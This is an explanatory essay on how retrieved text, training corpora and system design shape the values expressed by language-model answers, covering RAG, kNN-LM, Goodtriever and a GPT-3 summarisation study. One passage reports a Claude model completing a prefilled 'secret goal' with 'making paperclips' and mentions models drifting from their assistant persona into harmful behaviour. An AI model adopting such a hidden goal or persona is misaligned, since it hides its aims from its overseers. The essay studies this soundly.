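# Retrieved Text, Learned Behaviour and Responsibility for an AI System's Values

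## Language models, stored text and alignment

A language model is a computer program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given text. It can write by predicting repeatedly, which is how chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers. People ask these assistants about train times and tax forms, but also whether to forgive a parent or go to the police, and readers may find the advice kind, harsh or plainly wrong. Human writing can enter such a reply in two ways. The system may have found a passage and quoted or reworked it, or the model may have composed the reply from patterns it learned by training on a large amount of text. Who is responsible for the advice may depend on which of these happened, and that is hard to judge without some idea of how the system works.

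### Writing one token at a time

What a language model puts out at each step is a list of probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, give the example of the string "So long and thanks for". Their model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program then picks a word according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the string and runs the model again on the longer string, and now "the" leads with 0.77. The loop ends when the model produces a special marker for the end of the response. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

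The program usually picks with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model produces answers because they are likely continuations of questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it does the same for "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Moral questions work the same way. The model assigns some probability to "Yes", some to "No" and some to "It", as in "It depends", and the program picks one.

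The text in the model's input and the model's parameters determine those probabilities. The parameters are numbers inside the model, and most of them are weights, by which the model multiplies its inputs. Current models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. Training sets their values, and no programmer writes a rule about theft into them.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training begins with a corpus, a body of text. Developers of open models mostly start from Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots made by a nonprofit, and add more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model predicts each next token of this corpus. After each wrong prediction, the training program changes the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely next time. A model can learn a great deal from this simple exercise. To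 complete "The square root of 4 is" it needs some arithmetic, and to complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" it needs some literary history. Jurafsky and Martin give a less welcome example, in which a model that often meets "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors with men, even though nobody stated that association in the text.

The Allen Institute for AI has published a far fuller record of one training effort than most leading developers disclose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The institute then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised chips. The later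 training that turned it into an assistant took about nine days. The institute released the training text along with the model, which lets outsiders check what went in and helps with data attribution, the estimation of how much particular training examples contributed to an output.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer requests. When an early OpenAI model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers address this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. They first show the model tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the responses. Some of these responses already reflect a moral stance, such as refusing to explain how to get someone's social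 security number.

Preference training comes next, and it involves values more openly. Each example has a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt is a question about how to embezzle money. The chosen answer is a refusal that describes embezzlement as a felony, and the rejected one is a recommendation to use fake expense reports. Training makes answers like the chosen one more probable and answers like the rejected one less probable. People made the choices in the earliest datasets, but another language model can also make them. The chosen answer need not be good. In one public dataset, the chosen answer to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie includes the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Such data still seem to help, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

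Many developers finish training with problems in mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer without human judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they also increasingly fine-tune on synthetic text, which an algorithm generates. Some of the text that shapes an assistant therefore has no human author in the ordinary sense, although people decided to generate and use it.

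### Looking text up

Once training ends, the parameters stay as they are. The model has no information about yesterday's news or a firm's internal files, it sometimes invents answers, and it cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, credit the term to Lewis and colleagues and describe the basic design, which has the following parts:

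- a datastore, that is, a searchable corpus that its operator can update without retraining the model;
- a retriever, which selects and ranks passages from the datastore for a given question;
- a generator, the language model that writes the answer.

The operator splits the documents into manageable pieces and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, the system may first reword it to make a better search query. The retriever then scores the pieces against the query, either by shared words or by a numerical comparison of meaning, and returns the best few. The system adds these pieces, which other people wrote, to the generator's input along with the question, and the generator writes its answer token by token as already described.

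Retrieved text changes the probabilities for the current answer but not the model's parameters. Jurafsky and Martin make the general point that whatever a model gains from its input is lost when the conversation ends. The same web page can easily be in both the datastore and the pretraining data. If a passage on it gives bad advice, the operator can delete that passage from the datastore so that the retriever no longer returns it, but deleting the web page will not undo its effect on the parameters.

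How much training text a model's parameters retain is a separate question. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that the company's models do not keep copies of the text they were trained on. This claim is in tension with research on memorization, in which models reproduce particular training passages.

### One question in three systems

Suppose someone asks "Should I report a colleague who steals?" and the web has only two relevant passages (both invented here). A company's staff handbook has the rule "Staff must report any theft by a colleague to a manager within one working day, however small the sum." An advice columnist wrote "Talk to them first. People who steal at work are often desperate."

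A traditional search engine shows both passages word for word, with links, and all the advice comes from identifiable writers. The engine selects and orders the passages, which matters, but the user can see that the two writers disagree and has to decide between them alone.

In a RAG system, the retriever might find the same two passages and the generator might write, "Talk to your colleague today, and if they don't own up, tell a manager tomorrow." Each half of this advice comes from one of the passages, but neither the company nor the columnist proposed the compromise, and both might object to it. If the retriever had returned only the handbook, the answer would probably have been a plain yes.

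A model without retrieval gets only the question and perhaps some standing instructions from its developer, so the user has no retrieved passage to check its response against. It might write that the answer depends on how sure the user is and how serious the theft was. Pretraining on codes of conduct, novels, advice columns and forum arguments may have contributed to that sentence, as may fine-tuning on a few hundred examples about fraud.

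These systems differ by degree, and *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) provides a scale for comparing them. Search engines are at the extractive end because they output the sources themselves, and language models that answer without citations are at the abstractive end. The paper defines five points on the scale by what an answer's sentences may add to or take from the cited text. The table applies these definitions to the invented handbook.

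| Point on the scale | Relation to the cited text | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The answer is the source passage | "Staff must report any theft by a colleague to a manager within one working day, however small the sum." |
| Quoted | Exact quotations, with a few linking words | Under the handbook, "staff must report any theft by a colleague to a manager". |
| Paraphrased | Same information in new words | Employees have one working day to tell a manager about a colleague's theft, whatever the amount. |
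| Entailed | No more information than the source, possibly less | Staff have to tell a manager. |
| Abstractive | May add claims that no source supports | Tell a manager by tomorrow. Keeping quiet would be unfair to your honest colleagues. |

Appeals to fairness like the one in the last row are central to this subject. The handbook states a duty but gives no reason for it, so the reason must have come from somewhere else. However, the scale measures only added information, and an answer can change the moral weight of what the handbook says without adding any. If the handbook's next sentence promised leniency for a first offence, for example, an answer could omit that promise and still count as entailed.

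Assistants in use in 2026 mostly combine retrieval with a trained model, so their position on the scale varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system for this reason. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question as one or more queries and may send more after seeing the first results. It can also use details it has saved about the user, so a known vegan who asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones. The answer may include citations, which OpenAI warns can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

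Tang and colleagues distinguish such systems mainly by who decides the sequence of steps. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance whether all questions trigger a search or only certain ones. An agent is a language model that can operate other programs, and it chooses while running whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often. An assistant built as an agent could answer the question about the thieving colleague from sources in one conversation and from its parameters alone in the next.

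### Alignment

In this field, alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values people intend it to have. Jurafsky and Martin describe the goal as avoiding harm by acting in line with human needs and values, but call the concept underspecified: "whose needs? whose values?" In practice, developers have to choose an answer, and they have four main tools for implementing it.

Developers curate the training corpus by removing hate speech, adult content and other material before training starts. The filters' mistakes affect some people more than others. For example, classifiers meant to catch toxic writing often flag harmless text in African American English. Even when filtering works, models trained on the filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. The remaining text still over-represents writers from the United States and other rich countries.

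Fine-tuning on preferences is another, and the embezzlement example shows how directly it affects the model's answers. It passes on the judgement of the people or model that ranked the answers.

Developers also write policies down. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, developers write a document on safety and harm, use it to help generate training examples, and include it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. Claude's system prompt is thousands of tokens long and includes a sentence about caring for people's well-being. If the developer publishes it, a written policy has the advantage that outsiders can read it and disagree with it.

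Finally, filters around the finished model detect and block harmful inputs or outputs. They do not change the model's parameters, so the model may still readily produce the answers they block.

The tools do not all affect the same text. Cleaning a pretraining corpus does not change the pages a retriever may find next year, nor does cleaning a datastore remove what the model learned in pretraining. Preference training, policies and output filters can change the system's answers with or without retrieved passages, but they do not change the passages.

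Suppose an assistant gives someone the bad advice to keep quiet about a colleague's theft. A columnist may have written the sentence the advice came from. Someone else put the column into a corpus, a third person ranked answers during fine-tuning, and a company wrote the instructions and sold the product. If an answer consists of other people's words, whose values does it express, and who must correct those values?

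## What it means for the corpus or the system to carry a value

One answer is that the values are those of the people who wrote the words, because the system has none of its own to add. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. An output consists of fragments that people wrote.
2. The values that the output expresses are the values of the fragments.
3. The system only selects the fragments and joins them.
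4. So the values belong to the corpus.
5. So alignment is curation. Anyone who wants better values in the answers should put better text in the corpus.

Different evidence bears on each step. Research on memorization and on systems that copy stored text can show how often outputs consist of human-written fragments. Experiments with systems that rewrite retrieved passages test whether the values of the passages survive, and studies of how systems choose and cite sources test whether they "only" select. Step 4 is hard to defend if models can learn values from training text that does not state them. Step 5 depends partly on whether researchers can trace bad behaviour to particular training text and whether removing that text eliminates the behaviour.

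One difficulty, apparent without any experiments, is that the argument does not define how big a fragment is. If a fragment can be a single word, step 1 is true of nearly everything a language model or a person writes, but step 2 fails, because "Forgive him, don't report him" and "Report him, don't forgive him" consist of the same five words. If a fragment has to be a whole passage, step 2 becomes plausible, but step 1 is probably false of most answers that a model composes without retrieval. The argument works best for systems that reuse text in pieces large enough to have a moral point.

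### A machine that only looks things up

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that fits the argument almost perfectly, though nobody could build it in practice. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. A very large team of programmers picks out those in which one party's replies are all sensible, and the machine stores them. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth.

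Such a machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concludes, "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers." If it produces a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun is the clever one. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant play is no evidence of his own brilliance.

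Block does not extend this to every machine that people design. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he would count its intelligence as its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents did a lot to produce it. So for Block, whose intelligence a reply shows depends on how the reply came about, and the answer could differ between two machines that give identical replies.

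The same is only partly true of values, because writing a clever pun takes some cleverness, but people who are not cruel can write cruel remarks. Block suggests that the programmers would need to imagine a definite personality, and proposes his Aunt Bertha, answering silly questions to oblige her nephew. If Aunt Bertha thought thieves should hang (an example not in Block), the machine would recommend hanging even if every programmer who wrote its text opposed it, just as novelists often write views they don't hold.

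The machine also differs from real systems in ways that favour the corpus argument. Its programmers approved each reply for exactly that conversation. The advice columnist who wrote "Talk to them first" never saw the question about the thieving colleague, and may have been thinking of someone who took home a few pens. The machine also chooses among replies at random, so it has no policy about which to prefer. In another version, Block has the programmers supply just one reply at each point, so the machine has nothing to choose. A retriever has to choose for every question, and it chooses by a rule.

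### Two librarians

Imagine two librarians in the same library who may answer questions only by reading passages aloud. One always reads from the newest relevant book, and the other from the most borrowed one. In this library, the newest is the staff handbook and the most borrowed is a collection of advice columns. When someone asks whether to report a colleague who steals, the first librarian reads "Staff must report any theft" and the second reads "Talk to them first."

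The two librarians have the same corpus and give opposite advice, so the difference must come from how they select from it. Yet neither librarian's rule has anything to do with theft or mercy.

A defender of the corpus argument can rightly point out that neither librarian could give advice that was not on the shelves, so both would be strict in a library with only the handbook. The librarian who prefers new books is also strict only by accident, since she will become lenient without changing her rule when the next volume of columns arrives. But a colleague who always looks for the harshest passage she can find would be harsh in almost any library. Her harshness looks much more like a value of her own, even though she writes none of the passages herself.

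Joining passages gives the selector still more power. Suppose someone asks, "Which of my colleagues should I keep an eye on?" and gets this answer: "People who steal at work are often desperate. Staff must report any theft by a colleague to a manager within one working day, however small the sum." Both sentences are exact quotations from the invented sources. Together they suggest watching colleagues who are short of money, although the columnist wrote the first as a plea for sympathy and the handbook contains no instruction to watch colleagues.

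Leaving words out can reverse a view. If a retired judge writes "I sent thieves to prison for thirty years, and I was wrong to", the first eight words are an accurate quotation and a fair summary of the judge's career, but not of the judge's opinion.

### The swap test

The librarians suggest a way to measure where a difference in values comes from. For a given value, such as "people should report a colleague's theft", and a set of questions on which it might show, let V(S, C) be the rate at which system S, using corpus C, expresses that value. To estimate this rate, researchers would put each question to the system many times and have readers count the answers that express the value. They would then change either the corpus or the system, keeping the other the same each time.

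The figures in this example are invented.

| | Strict corpus | Lenient corpus | Effect of swapping the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| System 2 | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Effect of swapping the system | 20 points | 20 points | |

The corpus effect is the average of the two differences between corpora, (60 + 60) / 2 = 60 points. The system effect is the average of the two differences between systems, (20 + 20) / 2 = 20 points. The interaction measures whether the corpus matters more to one system than to the other. It is the difference between the corpus effects in the two systems, 60 − 60 = 0. With these numbers, it is fair to say that the strictness comes mostly from the corpus and a little from the system.

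Now we replace System 2 with System 3, which ignores the passages it receives and recommends reporting 60% of the time with either corpus. Swapping the corpus still changes System 1's rate by 60 points but doesn't change System 3's, so the average corpus effect is 30 points. Switching from System 3 to System 1 raises the rate by 30 points with the strict corpus and lowers it by 30 with the lenient one, so the average system effect is zero, even though the choice of system matters a good deal with either corpus. The interaction is 60 − 0 = 60 points.

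In this second case, the strictness has no single location. An operator who wants milder advice from System 1 can change the corpus, but the same change would not make System 3's advice milder. How much the corpus matters depends on the system that reads it, so an average over the two systems describes neither. The same problem would arise if the systems read the same passage differently, for example if one treated a strict rule as advice and the other treated it as an example of what to avoid.

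The results also depend on what the experimenter compares. Two corpora with nearly the same text will produce a corpus effect near zero whatever the systems are like. Saying that a value is "in the system" therefore means that it persists over a particular range of corpora.

The test is simplest when the corpus is a datastore, as in experiments on systems that copy or rewrite stored text. Swapping a pretraining corpus also changes the model, so the experimenter has to train two models with the same design and training procedure, which is expensive for large models. This shows what the corpus contributes under that procedure.

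### What GPT-3 did to other people's texts

In 2021, before extensive fine-tuning was normal, a team whose members had ties to ten countries ran an early, partial version of this experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) gave a first account, and *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reported the tests in full. The team chose well-known texts whose values might clash with majority opinion in the United States and asked GPT-3 to summarise each one, using either "TL;DR", internet shorthand for a summary, or an instruction to summarise it for a second grader.

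| Text | Value in the original | Runs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, 1996 | Owning a gun is a privilege and public safety comes first | 6 | 4 kept the value, 1 reversed it, 1 blamed the Greens party |
| Passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men who want a woman to resist and then give in | 9 | 3 kept the value reasonably well, 6 changed it |
| Speech by Angela Merkel, 2015 | A duty to refugees, grounded in the German constitution | 20 | 6 stayed close, 10 drifted, 5 were irrelevant or made little sense (the published counts add up to 21) |

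The reversed summary of the gun law described it as a step towards confiscating all firearms and ending the right to self-defence, and advised readers to contact their representatives. One summary of Merkel's speech began "I am in favor of limiting immigration". The de Beauvoir results are the most telling for the corpus argument, because in some of them GPT-3 copied almost every word and still did not preserve the value. One French output repeated the whole passage and added a sentence describing it as a call to rape. Another repeated it but inserted a negation, so that the ideal woman no longer submitted freely to the man's domination.

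Johnson and colleagues point to the training data, which was over 93% English and drew heavily on American sources, as the source of the new values. They compare the outputs with the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. In that survey, 28.3% of American respondents said they had carried a knife, gun or other weapon for security, against 4.7% of Australians. This evidence makes an American origin plausible for the summary of the gun law, but it does not connect the summary to any particular training text.

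A defender of the corpus argument might accept this explanation and reply that the values still came from a corpus, the one used in training rather than the text GPT-3 was summarising. The tests cannot show whether that is right, because the team changed the text and never the system, so they filled in only one row of the swap test. Filling in another would require giving the same texts to a comparable model trained on, say, mostly French or Australian writing.

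The rates are rough because the team looked for texts likely to cause trouble, judged the outputs together, and tested a model that OpenAI was updating at the time. Since a pretrained model only continues text, a campaigner's post about gun rights may have been a likely continuation of a gun law followed by "TL;DR". GPT-3's summaries of UN and UNESCO texts kept the original values better. The team suggests that language written to achieve consensus is less prone to this kind of drift. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3's training data included many ordinary summaries of UN documents.

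### Expressing, being disposed and endorsing

Johnson and colleagues do not claim that GPT-3 had "fixed or internally held values", and their results do not depend on that claim. People use "having a value" to mean several things that do not always occur together.

An output expresses a value if a reader can find the value in it, whatever produced the output. A single output can meet this definition, as the summary that defended gun ownership did.

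A system has a disposition if it would express the value reliably over a range of inputs, including untried ones. Block describes a disposition, to a first approximation, as a set of statements of the form "if this input occurs, that output follows". If one summary in six defends gun ownership, that is poor evidence of a disposition to defend it, though it may be evidence of a weak tendency. A high V across many phrasings and corpora would be much better evidence. A disposition does not require understanding, so if Block's machine stored the replies of an Aunt Bertha who supported hanging, it would have a very stable disposition to recommend hanging.

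Someone endorses a value if they accept it as their own and would stand by it. The columnist presumably endorses talking to a colleague first, and a company may endorse a policy that it publishes. Whether a language model can endorse anything is disputed, and V cannot settle the question, because someone who only acted as if they held a value could produce the same rates as someone who endorsed it.

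The corpus argument is appealing partly because it mixes these up. An output can express a value that nobody involved endorses, as the answer about desperate colleagues does, and a system that endorses nothing can still be disposed to turn many different texts into the same advice. So even though people endorsed the values in the fragments and the system endorses nothing, the values in the output need not be those people's. This doesn't settle who has to answer for the advice, which depends on what people knew and could control as well as on what caused it.

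### Parrots, card catalogues and characters

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known description of language models as recombiners of human text. It describes a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without any reference to meaning. The paper argues that readers find the result coherent because they are used to looking for a writer's intentions, even when there are none. If this is right, the model cannot endorse anything.

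The model may still add something of its own. Bender and colleagues argue that models can amplify the biases in their training text, in which case the output may be more prejudiced than the corpus. They also recount how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. His post was not hostile, which shows that a system can produce something worse than its source by distorting it.

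Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They hold that individual people create new beliefs and values, which these technologies pass on and reorganise. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi, who co-wrote that paper, compares models to the card catalogues of old libraries in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), and denies that models have beliefs, desires or intentions.

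This position fits the idea that values start with people, but it gives little support to the claim that the system only selects and joins. A market price depends on what thousands of buyers and sellers want, and usually none of them chose it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as social technology*, give the example of the nineteenth-century grain trade in Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades, and the owners of grain elevators could mix in just enough good grain to sell poor grain at a higher grade. The farmers had supplied all the grain, but many felt robbed by the grading. Shalizi also grants in a footnote that training on human feedback aims, to some extent, at a distribution of text different from that of the corpus. The people whose values matter therefore include some who contributed ratings but no text.

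Other researchers are more willing to attribute values to something inside the system. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author. In one of their examples, a pretrained model completes a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. He gives her a lukewarm one. It makes sense to call David selfish, but not to infer that the model is. Similarly, they think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's values, but are more doubtful about doing so for the model.

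One of their cases supports the corpus argument. When a response from Claude Opus 4 began with a prewritten thought about not revealing its "secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock figure in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged such a goal, and think the model took the goal from stories about AI in its pretraining text. If so, the output expressed a value that came from the corpus and that the Assistant has no general disposition towards.

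*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of several models that tracks how far each is operating as its usual Assistant persona. When the researchers pushed the activity along this direction, the models became more helpful and less harmful. When they pushed the other way, the models identified more often as something else. Models can also drift from this persona during use, sometimes into harmful or bizarre behaviour. This is good evidence that the trained model has a disposition that is not perfectly stable, but it is not evidence of endorsement. Anthropic is also unsure, in its short summary of the *persona selection model*, whether later training gives models goals that are independent of any persona.

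The disagreement about where the values are makes little difference to whether developers should curate training text. Bender and colleagues want developers to collect only as much of it as they can afford to document. Marks and colleagues, who locate the values in a character, recommend adding examples of good AI characters to the training data, since the model draws on such text when it simulates the Assistant. Step 5 is the stronger claim that alignment is only curation. That would be true only if changing the retriever's rule, the ratings or the system prompt left the values in the answers unchanged.

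## Systems that build answers by copying stored text

The corpus argument begins with the claim that an output consists of fragments people wrote. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers built several language models for which this is true or nearly true. They were small research prototypes, and assistants in 2026 mostly use RAG instead. But the prototypes suit the swap test well because their stored text is easy to replace.

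### Looking up the next word

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached a datastore to an ordinary language model. To fill it, a program runs the model once over a collection of text. For every word in the collection, it stores the word itself and a vector (a list of numbers) that the model computes from the words before it. The combined system, called a nearest-neighbour language model or kNN-LM, then chooses each new word as follows:

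1. The model turns the text so far into a vector.
2. A search program finds the k stored vectors closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024.
3. The program reads off the word that followed each of these stored contexts and gives it a weight of e^(−d), where d is the distance, so close matches count for much more than distant ones. Adding up the weights for each word and dividing by the total gives a probability, p_kNN. A word that followed none of the neighbours gets zero.
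4. The program mixes this with the model's own probability, p_LM, using the formula p = λ·p_kNN + (1−λ)·p_LM, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the text so far is "If a colleague steals, you should", and k is only 3. Two of the neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, come from staff handbooks and continue with "report". The other, also at distance 2, comes from an advice column and continues with "talk". The weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so p_kNN for "report" is (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.638 = 0.79, and for "talk" it is 0.21. The model alone would give "talk" a higher probability than "report".

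| Next word | Model alone (λ = 0) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.65 | Datastore alone (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| talk | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| wait | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |

In the invented example, the most likely word changes from "talk" to "report" when λ passes about 0.41. Khandelwal and colleagues chose λ to make predictions accurate. The best value was 0.25 when the datastore held the same Wikipedia text the model had trained on, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia used a datastore of books to predict text from books. A λ tuned for accuracy would therefore determine whether the example's answer was to report a colleague or talk to them, even with the same text and model.

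λ also limits what exchanging the datastore can do. If the model stays the same, so does the p_LM term, and the probability of a word changes by λ times the change in p_kNN. At λ = 0.25, no exchange of text can move any next word by more than 25 percentage points. The effect on a whole answer can be larger, because each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next.

The datastore improved predictions a lot. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The Wikipedia-trained model had a perplexity of 34.8 on books, which fell to 20.5 with a datastore of books. A model trained on books reached 11.9, so looking up text from books gave a bit over 60% of the improvement that training on books gave. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens with a datastore of 3 billion tokens did better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

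However, the lookup depends on what the model has learned about which contexts are similar. Simple statistics on short word sequences, used in place of the vector search, improved perplexity by only 0.2 points, whereas the vector search improved it by about 2. Two models could therefore find different neighbours in the same datastore.

### Copying whole phrases

A kNN-LM takes one word at a time from its datastore, so an answer may contain no phrase that anybody wrote. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes NPM, a model that fills a blank in a sentence only with a phrase copied from a reference corpus, not with words from its own vocabulary. This is roughly a kNN-LM with λ fixed at 1. Given "Hagios Demetrios is located in" followed by a blank, NPM looks for stored words whose vectors match the start and end of the missing phrase. It can find "Thessaloniki"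 in a sentence about that city's patron saint. An operator can replace the corpus without retraining NPM.

Training still supplies the encoder, which turns text into vectors. The training program blanks out phrases that also occur elsewhere in the same batch of text, and adjusts the encoder so that the vector for the blank lies close to the vectors for the other occurrences. Min and colleagues report that NPM is particularly good at separating the senses of a word, such as "cheap" meaning inexpensive and "cheap" meaning badly made. A buyer might use the first sense as praise and the second as a complaint. Every word NPM outputs comes from the corpus, but it relies on its parameters to distinguish these senses.

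Unlike NPM, which only fills blanks, the system in *Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) writes continuous text by copying and pasting stored phrases. One encoder represents the text so far, another represents the stored phrases in their original contexts, and the system picks the phrase that fits best. It can also take single tokens from an ordinary vocabulary, which it needs when no stored phrase fits. In the paper's illustration, the system continues "The Dune film was released" with a copied release date and then the copied phrase "and was extremely well-received by critics and audiences". If that phrase had come from an article about another film, the person who wrote it would have been praising that film rather than *Dune*.

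Most of the copied pieces are much shorter than that. When the system always took the best-fitting phrase, 58% of the pieces were single words, compared with 43% when it picked with some randomness. Pieces of six words made up less than 3% in both cases. The theft rule in the invented staff handbook is 19 words long, so this system would be unlikely to copy it whole. Step 1 of the corpus argument is close to true here, but the fragments are usually too small to support step 2, the claim that the output has the fragments' values.

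The system in *Retrieval Is Accurate Generation* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) can choose directly from 137 million Wikipedia phrases, each traceable to its article. Yet it produced the best text when about 89% of the units it chose were ordinary tokens and the rest were retrieved phrases. Cao and colleagues explain that a badly chosen phrase disrupts the text that follows more than a badly chosen token does.

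They also changed how the system learned to select phrases, without changing the phrases themselves. At first, rules based largely on grammar determined which phrase the system should learn to pick at each point. The researchers then let the system replace these targets with valid phrases that it scored higher. After two rounds, its score on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, rose from 7.9 to 81.6. MAUVE does not measure values, and Cao and colleagues leave alignment to future work. But the result suggests that "the system only selects" understates the role of selection, since the same stored phrases produced very poor or good text depending on how the selector was trained.

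In the same comparison, a kNN-LM scored 13.1, while the ordinary model it was based on scored 42.6. The kNN-LM also took about six times as long to write. This helps explain why the approach did not become the standard way to build assistants.

### Steering with toxic comments

*Goodtriever* comes closer to a swap test on something like a value. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *Goodtriever*, built two datastores from online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The toxic datastore held comments that at least half the raters had marked as toxic, and the non-toxic one held comments that no rater had. For each new word, the system searches both and combines the results with the base model's probability:

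p ∝ p_LM × (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

Here p⁺ is the word's probability under the non-toxic datastore, p⁻ is its probability under the toxic one, and α sets the strength of the steering. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the base model gives "idiot" and "neighbour" a probability of 0.2 each (these numbers are invented). If "idiot" has a p⁺ of 0.01 and a p⁻ of 0.04, the ratio is 1/4. If "neighbour" has 0.10 and 0.05, the ratio is 2. With α = 1, multiplying each ratio by 0.2 gives 0.05 and 0.40, so "neighbour" is now eight times as likely as "idiot". With α = 0, the datastores would have no effect.

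Pozzobon and colleagues gave each system 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings and had it write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives each opening's highest score, averaged over all openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

| Base model | Worst score, model alone | Worst score, with datastores | Openings with a toxic continuation, model alone | Openings with a toxic continuation, with datastores |
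|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.39 | 0.22 | 25% | 4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 25% | 4% |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 39% | 16% |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.45 | 0.34 | 38% | 20% |

Adding the datastores lowered the share of openings with a toxic continuation by 18 to 23 percentage points, whichever base model they were attached to. But with the same datastores, OPT 1.3B still produced toxic text for five times as many openings as GPT-2 large. Some of that difference may come from the different settings the OPT models needed to work well.

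The base model also determines which words the datastores can influence. Before combining the probabilities, the program discards the words the base model rates least likely, so the datastores can only reweight the rest. In a kNN-LM, by contrast, the datastore can introduce a word that the model gave almost no probability.

The most awkward result for the corpus argument comes from a version with only the toxic datastore, in which the base model's own probabilities replaced the non-toxic ones. With GPT-2 large, this version reduced the worst score to 0.23 and the share of openings with a toxic continuation to 4%, nearly the same as the full system, although the text was less fluent. Because the formula divides by p⁻, adding only toxic comments made the output less toxic, so its values were the opposite of those in the stored text.

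Pozzobon and colleagues warn that somebody could produce harmful text by treating the toxic datastore as the desirable one. They did not run this experiment, but under their formula the output would almost certainly become more toxic. The same comments can therefore push a system towards insults or away from them. A defender of the corpus argument could fairly reply that the raters' labels are also part of the corpus and also came from people. But then the values would come from the raters and whoever chose the formula, not from the people who wrote the comments.

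Toxicity is a narrow measure of values. Polite advice to cheat an elderly relative would probably get a low toxicity score, and 20-token continuations are too short for much moral advice. With GPT-2 large, a smaller pair of datastores labelled automatically by the classifier did even better, with a worst score of 0.18. But the same classifier also graded the output, which may have made the result look better than it was.

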